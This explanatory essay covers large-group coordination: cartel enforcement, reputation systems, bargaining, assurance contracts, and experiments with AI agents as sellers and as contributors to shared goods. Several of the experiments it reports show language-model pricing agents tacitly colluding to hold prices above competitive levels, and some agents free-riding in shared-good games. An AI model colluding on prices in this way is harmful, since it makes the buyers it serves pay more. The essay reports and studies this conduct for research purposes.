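Sugaya and Wolitzky point to a cartel that works this way, the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers. Its more than 7,000 producers account for over 90 percent of Canadian output, and it monitors each member's sales. Producers who break the rules can be searched and fined, have their syrup impounded and eventually lose their farms. Thousands of sellers can evidently act together if there are individual records and effective sanctions, but this cartel also has the government's approval.

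Expelling defectors works for the buyers' association only if the benefit is a price reserved for members, since a legal price cap would also cover expelled buyers.

### Enforcement among strangers

The buyers' association has a membership list, but in many large groups people deal with a different stranger each time and know nothing about that person's past. Kandori (1992) and Ellison (1994), whose work Wolitzky surveys, showed that cooperation is possible even then. Everyone starts by cooperating, but anyone who has been cheated starts cheating everyone they meet. Cheating spreads until it eventually reaches the person who started it. The number of people affected roughly doubles each round at first, so even a group of 40,000 would break down within a few dozen rounds. People who care enough about their future payoffs therefore have a reason not to cheat first.

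Ellison modified the strategy so that a group could recover from occasional mistakes. People who always cheat are a bigger problem. Wolitzky describes a proof that if each member independently has even a small chance of being one of these people, the average payoff in a large enough anonymous group falls almost to what it would be if everyone defected. If one person in 1,000 always cheated, a group of 40,000 would include about 40 such people.

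Recognising one's partners solves the problem only if the same people meet often enough to punish each other directly. Otherwise they need information from third parties. Wolitzky shows that gossip can be enough if members tell each partner what they know about everyone else. Online markets such as eBay use central ratings for the same purpose.

Ratings are less effective when a cheat can discard a bad one by rejoining under a new name. One remedy is to make newcomers trade on unfavourable terms for a while, which discourages cheats from starting again. What the record contains also matters. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, show that records based on both partners' actions can support more kinds of behaviour than records based only on a person's own. A record that lists only a person's own defections doesn't show whether they cheated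 an honest partner or punished a cheat.

### Who pays for the punishment

Punishing a defector is itself a collective good, so members are tempted to free-ride on it. A seller that spent $10,000 on catching and punishing a rival would be protecting its own $600,000 a year, but a buyer who spent an evening chasing another member's missing 50 cents would gain almost nothing.

Wolitzky describes how this problem affected eBay. A buyer who expects never to deal with a seller again has little reason to leave a rating, and before 2008 a bad rating could also provoke one in return. Sellers disproportionately rated buyers soon after the buyers had rated them, especially when both ratings were negative. eBay then stopped sellers from leaving bad ratings for buyers. Punishing people can be difficult offline too. Wolitzky reports that school committees in ethnically diverse parts of western Kenya put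 less pressure on parents who owed fees, and that schools there had less funding. One explanation is that people find it easier to sanction members of their own ethnic group.

Small groups don't escape the problem entirely. A general price war would cost each of the three loyal sellers the 50,000 dollars a month it was trying to protect. Ivaldi and colleagues stress that retaliation is credible only if it is in the interest of the firms that carry it out. They cite a case in which shipping companies were said to have chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with one rival's vessels, a tactic that can be cheaper than cutting prices everywhere.

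### What delegates make easier for each side

Besides keeping payment records at low cost, delegates in a large group could suspend a member's discount after a missed payment, without anyone having to volunteer as the enforcer. They could wait a week first in case the member's card had expired. This could give buyers a workable sanction that they would otherwise lack.

However, delegates may make it harder to maintain a persistent identity. As Sharp and colleagues observed, one user can run many agents, and a buyer with a bad record could send a new one. A shared record therefore has to be tied to the person or firm behind the agent rather than to the agent itself.

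Four sellers don't need these mechanisms. They already know who their rivals are, and each seller's delegate has only three others to watch. If it can observe their actual prices, it can avoid price wars caused by bad luck. It can also target a cheating seller by offering the competitive price only to that seller's 10,000 customers, while its own customers keep paying the higher price. This targeting would work less well if the buyers' delegates compared offers, because the loyal sellers' customers would soon ask for the same price.

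The buyers may have more to gain from better enforcement, since they start with almost none, but no buyer can set it up alone. They first have to agree on who keeps the record, what counts as a missed payment and who may suspend a member. A seller can tell its delegate to watch for defectors and retaliate without needing anyone else's agreement.

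## Experiments on how the number of AI agents changes coordination

Economists can't tell from theory whether patient sellers will actually keep their prices high, so they have put people, and more recently AI agents, into small artificial markets to see what happens as the number of sellers grows. Other researchers have placed AI agents in larger groups that share a collective good, which is closer to the position of the 40,000 buyers.

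### People and simple algorithms as sellers

In the usual experiment with people, each participant runs a firm and decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The firms are colluding if they produce less than the *Nash* level, at which no firm could earn more by changing only its own output. In *Two are Few and Four are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001) compared markets with two, three, four and five firms. They found some collusion in markets with two firms, while those with three tended to produce at the Nash level. Markets with four or five firms never colluded, and some produced almost as much as firms with no influence over the price would.

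More time to learn doesn't seem to help four firms collude. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let people play for 1,200 periods. Two-firm markets slowly became collusive, but no four-firm market did so permanently. This suggests that the four sellers in our example would struggle to hold their overcharge without talking to each other.

The first experiments with software mostly used two sellers. A 2020 study by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues used *Q-learning* agents, which learn by trial and error how profitable each price is in each situation. Pairs of these agents learned to charge more than the competitive price. According to Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), they also learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price. Such agents become impractical as sellers are added, because they need a separate entry for every combination of recent prices. With 20 possible prices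 and a memory of one round, there are 400 combinations for two sellers and 3.2 million for five.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in a simulated market and told them to maximise long-run profit. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price without communicating, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far above it they priced. Their written plans often mentioned avoiding price wars.

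Assad, Clark and colleagues also found evidence in a real market, where German petrol stations adopted pricing software that predated language-model agents. In local markets with two stations, margins rose after both had adopted the software but not when only one had.

### From two AI sellers to five

Keppo and colleagues varied the number of sellers. The sellers were AI agents, all copies of the same open-source reasoning model from DeepSeek. Each unit cost a seller 1 dollar to supply. The agents set prices every round without communicating. They could see up to 100 past rounds of prices and of their own sales and profits, but they weren't told how demand worked. Their instructions set a discount factor of 0.95. A run ended when all the prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. The researchers ran each market ten times.

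Prices ended up 22 percent above the competitive price with two sellers, 36 percent with three, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. All these percentages use the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47 dollars, as the baseline, but the competitive price falls as sellers are added. Lee puts it at 1.33 dollars for four sellers facing the same demand.

The table shows the results of applying the demand equation to each number of sellers. It also shows the estimated share of the collusive gain, which is how far profits rose from the competitive level towards the most the sellers could earn together. This estimate assumes that every seller charged the average price.

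| Sellers | Average price (dollars) | Above the two-seller competitive price | Above the competitive price for that many sellers | Share of collusive gain | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 91% | 195 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 100% | 208 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 57% | 542 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% | 36% | Never |

Collusion became harder with more than three sellers, but less sharply than the original percentages suggest. Three sellers reached the monopoly price, which may have been easier to settle on because it is a round number. Five sellers never settled on a price but still charged about 15 percent more than the competitive level. That figure may understate their prices, because Keppo and colleagues report the lowest price in the last round when prices don't settle.

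Impatience can't explain the decline. If any price cut led permanently to competitive prices, the demand equation implies that two sellers would need a discount factor of about 0.39 to resist the most profitable cut, three would need 0.49, four 0.56 and five 0.62. All are far below the 0.95 in the agents' instructions. Uncertainty about rivals is a more likely cause, as it was for the human players who became less willing to try cooperating in larger groups. Groups of three AI sellers wrote that matching the others at 2.00 was best, while groups of five wrote about being undercut and avoiding a race to the bottom. These explanations fit the pattern, though they may not reflect what produced the prices.

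Differences between sellers weakened collusion even when there were only two. When one agent had a discount factor of 0.95 and the other cared only about the current round, prices were 10 percent above the competitive level instead of 22. When one seller couldn't see its rival's past prices, the figure fell to 7 percent. In a typical run, that seller kept its price at 1.60 even when the rival tried to lead the price up. The rival then settled at 1.55 to take some of that seller's customers.

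Pairing a language model with a Q-learning agent kept prices from settling and left them 2 to 8 percent above the competitive level. But pairing a larger language model with a smaller one barely changed the final price, although prices took more than twice as long to reach it. The smaller model ended up following the larger one. So a difference in capability between firms' delegates won't necessarily protect buyers.

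### Four sellers using different models

Real competitors may buy their agents from different companies. Lee tested markets of four sellers using inexpensive models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning set to the lowest available level. Demand was the same as in Keppo and colleagues' experiment, so the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. Lee ran each type of market 20 times, for 200 rounds each. The table shows the markets where all four sellers used the same model.

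| Model | Average price | Share of collusive gain | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 |

Four AI sellers can therefore keep prices high without talking, which groups of four people never did in the experiments of Huck and colleagues. The comparison is loose because the people chose quantities rather than prices. The choice of model also made a bigger difference in Lee's markets than increasing the number of sellers from two to five did in the earlier experiment.

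The GPT sellers captured none of the collusive gain because their prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly price that they lost more from departing customers than they gained from those who stayed. Judged by price alone, they would look like the most collusive sellers of the four, even though their profits look competitive. Buyers in these markets were worse off than they would have been under a cartel charging the monopoly price.

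The same problem affects a check that Keppo and colleagues ran with another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini. Two patient GPT-5-mini sellers raised prices further above the competitive level than DeepSeek sellers did (57 percent against 22 percent), but the demand equation implies that they secured much less of the collusive gain (about 14 percent against 91 percent). The profit measure is a better guide to how well sellers coordinate, though price elevation is a better guide to what buyers lose.

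An average can also combine very different outcomes. Every Gemini seller opened at a price of 3.00 in every run. In 16 of the 20 runs with four Gemini sellers, they lowered their prices to levels that earned close to the monopoly profit. In the other four runs, they stayed at 3.00, and each earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition.

Mixing models didn't reliably protect buyers. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers captured 92 percent of the collusive gain, more than either model did alone. Two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers captured 73 percent, three times the share captured by four DeepSeek sellers. Lee's explanation is that Gemini starts with the highest prices and that both Gemini and Claude rarely change their prices after about 30 rounds, so the market price tends to stay high.

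Adding GPT had the opposite effect, because it kept making small adjustments and the other sellers kept responding. Of the 100 runs that included GPT, 11 settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without it. Markets with one seller of each model captured 2 percent of the gain. The results for individual pairings are uncertain, since none remains statistically significant after Lee corrects for testing seven mixtures.

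### Whether anyone would punish a price cut

A price can stay high because sellers fear retaliation or because none of them tries to undercut the others. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel? (2026)* argues that only the first case is a cartel, and that observers can't distinguish the two from prices alone.

Lee's payoffs show how patient four sellers would have to be if the threat of retaliation were real. Each earns 0.20 a round at the monopoly price and 0.08 under competition. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others hold theirs earns 0.34. If a cut leads to competition for good, the choice is between 0.20 every round and 0.34 once followed by 0.08 every round. Holding the price is worthwhile if

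0.20/(1 − *d*) ≥ 0.34 + 0.08*d*/(1 − *d*),

which simplifies to *d* ≥ (0.34 − 0.20)/(0.34 − 0.08), or about 0.54. An even more tempting cut, to about 1.60, accounts for the slightly higher figure of 0.56 given earlier. Both are well below the 0.75 that the 1 − 1/*n* condition requires of four sellers with identical products, because some customers in Lee's market stay with a more expensive seller.

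But Lee's agents rarely retaliated once prices had settled. After round 30, Gemini sellers responded to a rival's undercutting by lowering their own price in the next round only 22 percent of the time, and Claude sellers only 18 percent. If a one-round cut to 1.50 had a one in five chance of starting a permanent price war, sellers would need a discount factor of about 0.85 to resist making the cut.

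In markets with two DeepSeek and two Gemini sellers, the DeepSeek sellers profited from this passivity. They charged about six cents less and earned more, and the Gemini sellers seldom responded. High prices in these markets therefore seem to depend more on agents not looking for chances to undercut than on the threat of punishment. A firm that told its delegate to look for such chances might lower prices, unless its rivals' delegates had learned to retaliate.

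Small changes in how a firm sets up its agent can also matter as much as the number of rivals. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of sellers in a market where every customer buys from the cheaper one. Agents that saw the full history of prices and posted a new price each round could keep prices high. Agents that saw only summaries of their own profits and set probabilities for different prices every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price.

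Evidence on whether instructions can prevent collusion is mixed. When Keppo and colleagues told pairs of patient GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid colluding, their prices fell to 1.04, barely above cost. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues found no reliable benefit from a written ban on collusion in a market where two firms choose quantities. Without any rules, severe collusion occurred in half of their runs. A system that monitored the market and penalised evidence of collusion cut that to 5.6 percent of runs.

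### Collective goods in groups of 4 and 64

The largest groups of sellers in these experiments had five members. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied much larger groups by having models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI write strategies in words and then turn them into computer programs. This made large groups practical because running a program takes much less computation than asking a language model for every move. Half of the prompts asked for a strategy that served the group, and half asked for a selfish one.

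The programs played three games, each lasting 20 rounds:

- **Public goods:** Each player either keeps 1 unit or puts it into a pot, which the game doubles and divides equally.
- **Collective risk:** Each player either keeps 1 unit or gives it up to prevent a disaster. Everyone receives 2 units if at least half of the group gives.
- **Common resource:** Players harvest a shared stock, such as a forest, which shrinks if too many of them take a lot.

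Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each had one of these agents. After playing in several groups, each user compared results with another user and tended to copy that user's model and attitude if that user had earned more. The table shows the outcome after about 2,000 generations of copying. Welfare efficiency runs from 0 percent for the group's lowest possible total payoff to 100 percent for its highest.

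| Game | Welfare efficiency, groups of 4 | Welfare efficiency, groups of 64 | Users with cooperative agents, groups of 4 | Users with cooperative agents, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Larger groups did much worse in every game, but their members also had less to gain from helping. In the public goods game, each unit contributed returns 2/*n* to every player, including the contributor. This marginal per capita return is 0.5 in a group of 4 and about 0.03 in a group of 64. Isaac and Walker held it constant when they compared group sizes, but Willis and colleagues didn't.

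In the collective risk game, the reward for making a decisive contribution is 2 units whatever the size of the group, but a player's contribution is less likely to be decisive in a large group. If everyone else contributes half the time, the probability that one player's contribution is decisive is 38 percent in a group of 4 and 10 percent in a group of 64. The expected benefit of giving up 1 unit is then 0.75 units in the small group and 0.20 in the large one.

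Copying also favours cooperation more in small groups. If half of all users have cooperative agents, an average of 1 in 16 randomly formed groups of four will have only cooperative agents. Members of these groups do well, and others copy them. For a group of 64, the chance of having only cooperative agents is about 1 in 18 quintillion.

Willis and colleagues also tested groups of up to 256 agents without any copying between users. In the common resource game, Claude and GPT agents with cooperative instructions achieved high welfare at every size, although Gemini agents reached only about half of the possible welfare in groups of 64. So a large group of delegates might manage a shared resource well if their owners all wanted them to, but it would fail if owners kept switching to whatever approach had earned someone else more.

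In the public goods game, agents ended up contributing about as little as people did by the end of the human experiments. Welfare efficiency in that game equals the share of moves in which agents contributed, so agents in groups of 64 contributed in 4 percent of moves. In the groups of 60 people that Weimann and colleagues tested at similar returns, contributions had fallen to between 3 and 8 percent by the last round.

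The agents also lacked most of the tools that might have helped them cooperate. They were anonymous and saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round. They couldn't talk, punish anyone or hand the decision to a common leader, which agents in some other simulations can do. A buyers' association with individual payment records would give its members' delegates much more information.

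Giving agents such tools may not be enough, because they may not use them. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), agents in groups of seven chose whether to join an institution whose members could pay to reward or punish each other. Llama 3.3 agents nearly always joined and contributed an average of 18.7 tokens out of 20, close to the 18.3 that people gave in the original experiment. They almost never punished anyone. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, joined only 28 percent of the time and contributed an average of 5.4 tokens. These models are now old, but the result is a reason not to assume that delegates will cooperate more as they get better at reasoning.

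### Groups with no conflict of interest

Large groups can fail even when every member wants the same outcome. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) uses a game in which each player submits a number and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. Players can't communicate or see each other's numbers. After each round, they learn whether the total was too high or too low, and in half of the games they also learn by how much.

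The table shows the average number of rounds that groups needed when they knew the size of the error. Unsolved games ended after 15 rounds and count as 15. The AI agents in these results reasoned in writing before choosing a number.

| Players | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 10.3 |
| 4–7 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 14.6 |
| 10–17 | 11.1 | 12.0 | 14.8 |

Larger groups struggled even though nobody could gain by free-riding. If ten players learn that their total is 20 too low and each adds 20, the new total is 180 too high. On average, AI groups overcorrected by almost 40 percent, while groups of people corrected about three-quarters of the error. In groups of 10 or more, 19 percent of people kept the same number throughout a game and left the adjusting to others, but none of the AI agents did.

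The models were between one and two years old, so newer agents may do better, and only four of the groups had ten or more players. If the ten players could communicate, they could agree that only one of them would make the correction, and they would hit the target in the next round.

### When one member stops paying

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested what happens when a group needs nearly everyone to contribute. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group collects less than 120 units, all six risk losing everything they have left. An equal share is 20 units, and contributing it is better for the group than contributing nothing only if the risk of loss is above 50 percent.

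Most agents contributed about an equal share regardless of the risk. Four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk. In a separate test, agents were told that only their own payoff mattered. Claude and Gemini agents almost stopped contributing when there was no risk, but still contributed about 20 units each when the risk was 10 percent. At that risk, GPT and Qwen agents cut their contributions to about 8 and 6 units, respectively. So an instruction to be selfish may make some delegates free-ride but not others.

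Gemini agents contributed exactly 2 units a round and never missed the target in all-Gemini groups. When one of the six was replaced with an agent from Alibaba's Qwen family, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen agents usually contributed for nine rounds and then skipped the last contribution, leaving the group just short. Groups of Claude or Grok agents did better with a Qwen member because they had collected more than they needed.

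As with the buyers' association, a rule that depends on every payment is more likely to fail in a larger group, but a larger group can cover missed payments with a smaller surcharge per member. If each member had a 5 percent chance of missing a payment, a 10 percent surcharge would raise a group of 64's chance of success from 4 percent to about 90 percent. The same surcharge wouldn't help a group of 6, because one missed payment would still leave it short.

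Huynh and colleagues also simulated users copying the models that earned more. When the population was a single group of six, copying favoured Qwen, the lowest contributor. In a population of 30 playing in random groups of six, it favoured Gemini whenever the risk was 50 or 90 percent. Within a single group, whoever contributes less earns more than the others, even if the group fails. In a larger population, agents also do better if their groups succeed. These results are consistent with those of Willis and colleagues, who kept the population at 512 and enlarged the groups, which makes it harder for any group to stand out by cooperating. Together, the two experiments suggest that cooperation survives better in small groups within a large population.

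### Sellers and citizens on one scale

The pricing experiment and the hidden-target game provide the best evidence that the number of agents matters by itself. Groups of four and five AI sellers did worse than groups of three, although in theory they were patient enough to hold the monopoly price. In the hidden-target game, larger groups did worse although no agent could gain by letting the others down. The collapse in groups of 64 is much bigger, but falling private returns and repeated copying could explain much of it.

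The Claude sellers secured 79 percent of their possible joint gain, while the large public goods groups secured 4 percent of theirs. These figures use similar scales, but comparing them does not establish that AI agents widen the coordination gap. The collective risk figures need an adjustment before they can be compared, because their zero point is worse than what a group gets if nobody contributes. Measured from that outcome, groups of 4 secured about 50 percent of the possible gain, and groups of 64 secured nothing.

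Groups of 4 in the three games secured between 50 and 91 percent of their possible gain, while Lee's markets of four identical sellers ranged from below zero to 79 percent, so sellers had no clear advantage over other groups of the same size. Their apparent advantage comes from comparing 4 sellers with 64 citizens, and those groups differed in more than size. The sellers could see each rival's prices and adjust their own every round. The citizens' agents were fixed programs that saw only a total, and their owners kept replacing them with more selfish ones.

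The pricing experiments also represent buyers only as a demand equation, so buyers can't organise, complain or bargain however high the price goes. Comparing how well sellers and buyers coordinate would take an experiment in which a few sellers' agents compete with many buyers' agents for the same money. Researchers could then vary the number of buyers while keeping each buyer's return from contributing the same, and let the buyers' agents talk, keep records and make binding promises.

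## What cheap bargaining and conditional promises can do for large groups

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining took no time or money, people would settle their conflicts efficiently without a regulator. Suppose a factory would earn an extra 300,000 dollars a year by increasing its emissions, and the added smoke would do 50 dollars' worth of harm a year to each of 10,000 residents, or 500,000 dollars in all. If the residents have a right to clean air, the factory can't afford to buy their consent. If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents can offer it 400,000 dollars a year not to increase its emissions, which leaves both sides better off than if it did. Emissions stay the same either way, but the residents end up richer when they hold the right.

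Real factories and residents rarely make such deals, partly because it costs too much to find, consult and bill 10,000 households. AI delegates could do most of that work, which is the best reason to expect them to narrow the coordination gap.

### Which costs fall

Before the 40,000 buyers can pay for a campaign, someone has to find them, learn what they want, draft terms they will accept and collect their money. If it took ten minutes to find each buyer and explain the overcharge, reaching all of them would take about 6,700 hours. At 30 dollars an hour, that would cost about 200,000 dollars, as much as the campaign. If each buyer's delegate could answer a query about the overcharge for 2 cents, reaching all of them would cost 800 dollars.

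Agents could also make it easier to learn people's preferences. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to infer what people want from ordinary language and behaviour, such as a home buyer repeatedly favouring houses near parks. This information can be useful even if some of it is false. In experiments with people, *Group size and common value public goods* found that communication helped larger groups more than smaller ones, although members of larger groups were slightly less truthful.

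Krier suggests that an agreement that costs 10,000 dollars in legal fees to draft today might cost pennies with AI agents. The terms could also be much more detailed. For example, residents of a street might charge a diesel delivery truck for driving past a child with asthma, but let a neighbour in labour through for nothing. Agents mainly use computing power rather than time, so, as Shahidi and colleagues point out, they can run many negotiations at once and keep them going for months.

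Delegates could collect payment through *escrow*, an account that holds money and releases it only when agreed conditions are met. Krier expects automated escrow and reputation systems to handle most enforcement, with courts as a fallback.

Easier bargaining also creates some new problems. Shahidi and colleagues warn that when AI makes applying for jobs almost effortless, employers receive too many applications to screen properly. Buyers' delegates might likewise receive thousands of campaign proposals. An organiser counting pledges would also have to check that they come from 40,000 different people rather than one person with 40,000 agents.

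These problems look manageable. A harder question is whether members would join an agreement that cost them nothing to negotiate.

### Staying out of a free negotiation

Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that economists had overlooked what "voluntary" means. People first decide whether to join the talks, and only those who join can bargain with each other.

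Suppose each member of a group would gain 10 dollars from a good that costs 25. Two members would lose money by buying it together, but three would come out 5 dollars ahead in total. Suppose also that talking is free, and that those who join the talks buy the good whenever their combined gain exceeds its cost, which they split equally.

In a group of three, everyone joins, because otherwise nobody gets the good. Each member pays 8.33 dollars and gains 1.67. In a larger group, a member gains by joining only if exactly two others join. If three others join, a fourth who joins pays 6.25 dollars for a good that would have been free.

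The group would do well if exactly three members joined, but each member would rather leave it to others. If all members reason alike and can't tell who will volunteer, each joins with a probability that makes joining and staying out equally attractive. In this example, members are indifferent when the chance that exactly three join is five times the chance that more than three do.

| Members | Average number who join | Chance of getting the good | Possible joint gain (dollars) |
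|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 100% | 5 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 23% | 15 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 5.7% | 75 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 3.5% | 975 |
| 40,000 | 0.7 | 3.3% | 399,975 |

The largest group fails about 97 percent of the time, even though it has no bargaining costs and would gain almost 400,000 dollars if just three people paid 8.33 dollars each.

Dixit and Olson find that outcomes in their model range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but that even very small transaction costs rule out the efficient outcome. Delegates might still reach it, because *Dynamic bargaining with voluntary participation and externalities* (2022) shows that everyone joins if the talks keep reopening until they do. People would lose patience with repeated talks, but delegates could reopen them every second. However, the first three members to arrive would have to turn down a deal that already paid them 5 dollars while they waited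 for the rest.

*Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (Hong and Lim, 2016) found that people playing Dixit and Olson's game fell short of the efficient outcome, but by somewhat less than the theory predicts. In a different experiment, *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010) found that few players joined a coalition if membership meant acting fully in its common interest. But when everyone had to help negotiate the lowest contribution that all would accept, groups often came close to the best possible result. This suggests that the decision to take part is a bigger obstacle than the bargaining.

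### Members who hide what the good is worth to them

Even people who take part may not be honest about what they want. Krier gives the example of a developer who needs the consent of every homeowner in a neighbourhood, any of whom could hold out for an absurd price. He proposes a voluntary bargaining club. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, software combines the figures into one offer to the developer, and everyone receives the same amount if the deal goes through. Krier argues that homeowners would gain nothing by exaggerating, because it might prevent the deal and wouldn't raise the payment.

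However, if the common price depends on the highest figure anyone enters, that person can raise it by exaggerating. The developer can remove the reason to lie by fixing the price in advance, but then a large group will almost never agree unanimously. Suppose the developer can afford 1,500 dollars per home, and the lowest payment each homeowner would accept is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2,000 dollars. That minimum averages 1,000 dollars, so the project is usually worth more than it costs the neighbourhood. The chance that everyone accepts 1,500 dollars is 32 percent with 4 homes and about one in 3 trillion with 100.

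Better bargaining rules wouldn't solve the large group's problem. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, prove that when everyone must agree and each person's valuation is private and independent of the others', the probability of an efficient agreement falls to zero as the group grows. In a large group, one person's reported valuation rarely decides the outcome, so people have little reason to be honest, whereas someone who exaggerates in a small group runs a real risk of losing the deal.

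For homeowners who persistently name extreme prices, Krier proposes a tax on the price they claim. An owner who priced a home at $10 million to block a project would pay tax on that amount. That could work, but a voluntary club can't tax people who never joined it. Dixit and Olson also end by outlining a form of coercion that would restore efficiency.

How much this matters depends on the good. Others can't easily check how much a resident minds smoke or noise. But the overcharge appears on every bill, and each of the 40,000 buyers would be asked to pay $5 to save $60, so they don't need to know each other's exact valuations. Their main difficulty is getting buyers to take part.

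### When both workers and firms have agents

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) applies similar reasoning to automation. In its model, a firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving, but the worker then spends less, which reduces sales at every firm in the sector. With ten firms, each bears only a tenth of the lost sales it causes, so each automates more than would be best for the ten together, whatever its rivals do.

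Suppose every worker has an AI agent that bargains for free. The agents could win severance pay, which would make automation less attractive and replace some of the lost spending. But the remaining harm falls mostly on rival firms' owners. In the model, workers who still have jobs at those firms haven't lost anything, so they have no claim to negotiate over.

The firms' agents could try to agree on a limit. The table applies the model's equations to ten firms, using Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative values. Each profit figure is the difference from what a firm would earn if no firm automated, as a share of its original wage bill.

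| Agreement | Tasks automated | Extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 1.2% |
| All ten firms | 35% | 6.1% |
| Nine firms: each member | 38.5% | 5.1% |
| Nine firms: the firm outside | 66.5% | 10.0% |

All ten firms gain from a full agreement, but each would gain more by staying out while the other nine kept to it. So ten principals with large stakes can fail to cooperate for the same reason as thousands with small ones. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that private bargaining can't solve the problem but a tax on automation could.

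Their case rests partly on the assumption that firms can't observe or verify how much their rivals automate. Delegates with access to payroll and purchasing records might make this verifiable and make an agreement binding on the firms that sign it, but firms would still have the same reason to refuse to sign.

### Pledges that depend on other pledges

Defenders of private bargaining respond by proposing to change what people promise. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, begins with a town that must build a dike six feet high to stop a flood. Someone who works on the dike alone wastes effort worth 100. Someone who stays home while the others work ends up with 950, compared with 900 for helping. People may therefore stay home because they fear acting alone or because they hope to free-ride, and these problems need different solutions.

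An *assurance contract* addresses the fear of wasted effort. The mayor announces that work will start only if enough people turn up, so nobody can waste effort on half a dike. Each person's promise to help is a *conditional commitment*, which binds them only if enough others make it too. People who dislike free-riding may now come forward, but a selfish person still prefers getting 950 by free-riding to getting 900 by helping.

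The mayor could go further and require everyone to take part. Nobody can then free-ride, because the town floods if even one person is absent. Tabarrok cites Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), among others, for the result that even purely selfish people may all contribute in this situation. But they may also all stay home, since anyone who expects even one refusal has no reason to go to the town hall.

Now suppose the 40,000 buyers' delegates circulate a pledge of 10 dollars per buyer towards the 200,000-dollar campaign. The pledge takes effect only if 20,000 buyers sign, so nobody can lose 10 dollars on a campaign that never happens. But if a buyer thinks each of the others has an even chance of signing, the probability that this buyer's pledge decides the outcome is about 0.4 percent. A decisive pledge brings a net gain of 50 dollars, so the expected gain from signing is about 20 cents. There is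 also a 50 percent chance that at least 20,000 others sign anyway and the buyer pays 10 dollars for nothing, which makes the expected loss 5 dollars. A delegate instructed to save money would therefore leave it to others to sign.

Raising the quota to all 40,000 buyers would make every pledge decisive and cut the price to 5 dollars each. But if one buyer in 1,000 never responded, about 40 signatures would be missing and the campaign would fail.

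### Paying people when a pledge fails

Tabarrok's own proposal, the *dominant assurance contract*, adds a bonus payment for signers if too few people sign. An organiser offers everyone the contract, and if enough people sign, they pay their share and the organiser provides the good.

Suppose the version that requires all 40,000 signatures also pays a one-cent bonus for signing. If at least one other buyer refuses, signing earns a cent and refusing earns nothing. If all the others sign, signing saves a buyer 60 dollars for a payment of 5, and refusing still earns nothing. Signing is better in both cases, so a buyer no longer has to guess what the others will do, and the expectation that others will refuse is no longer self-fulfilling.

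The unanimous version still fails if 40 buyers are missing. If the quota were 20,000 and buyers again expected each other to sign half the time, the bonus would need to be about 9.70 dollars to make signing worthwhile. If the pledge then fell one signature short, the organiser would owe about 194,000 dollars. An organiser who could risk that much could almost pay for the campaign directly.

Laboratory results are encouraging, but only for laboratory-sized groups. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) describes an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which dominant assurance contracts increased the provision of public goods. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok reports that his later experiments with the same two economists also worked.

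The large group does much worse when valuations are private. Suppose each buyer's saving is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 120 dollars, and only the buyer knows it. By Tabarrok's formula, the contract that raises the most would raise an average of about 4,800 dollars after bonuses, although the buyers together would gain 2.4 million. If four sellers also had 2.4 million dollars at stake together, with individual stakes of anything from 0 to 1.2 million, the best contract would raise about 500,000.

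The gap arises because an organiser can charge people only to the extent that each person might decide the outcome. Tabarrok thought the organiser's profit would grow in proportion to the number of members. A later paper, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, finds that profit grows only with the square root of that number, so a group 10,000 times as large yields 100 times the profit. In the buyers' case, 4,800 dollars would cover a 2,000-dollar campaign but not a 200,000-dollar one. The paper adds that advanced AI might ease the square-root limit by better predicting what people value.

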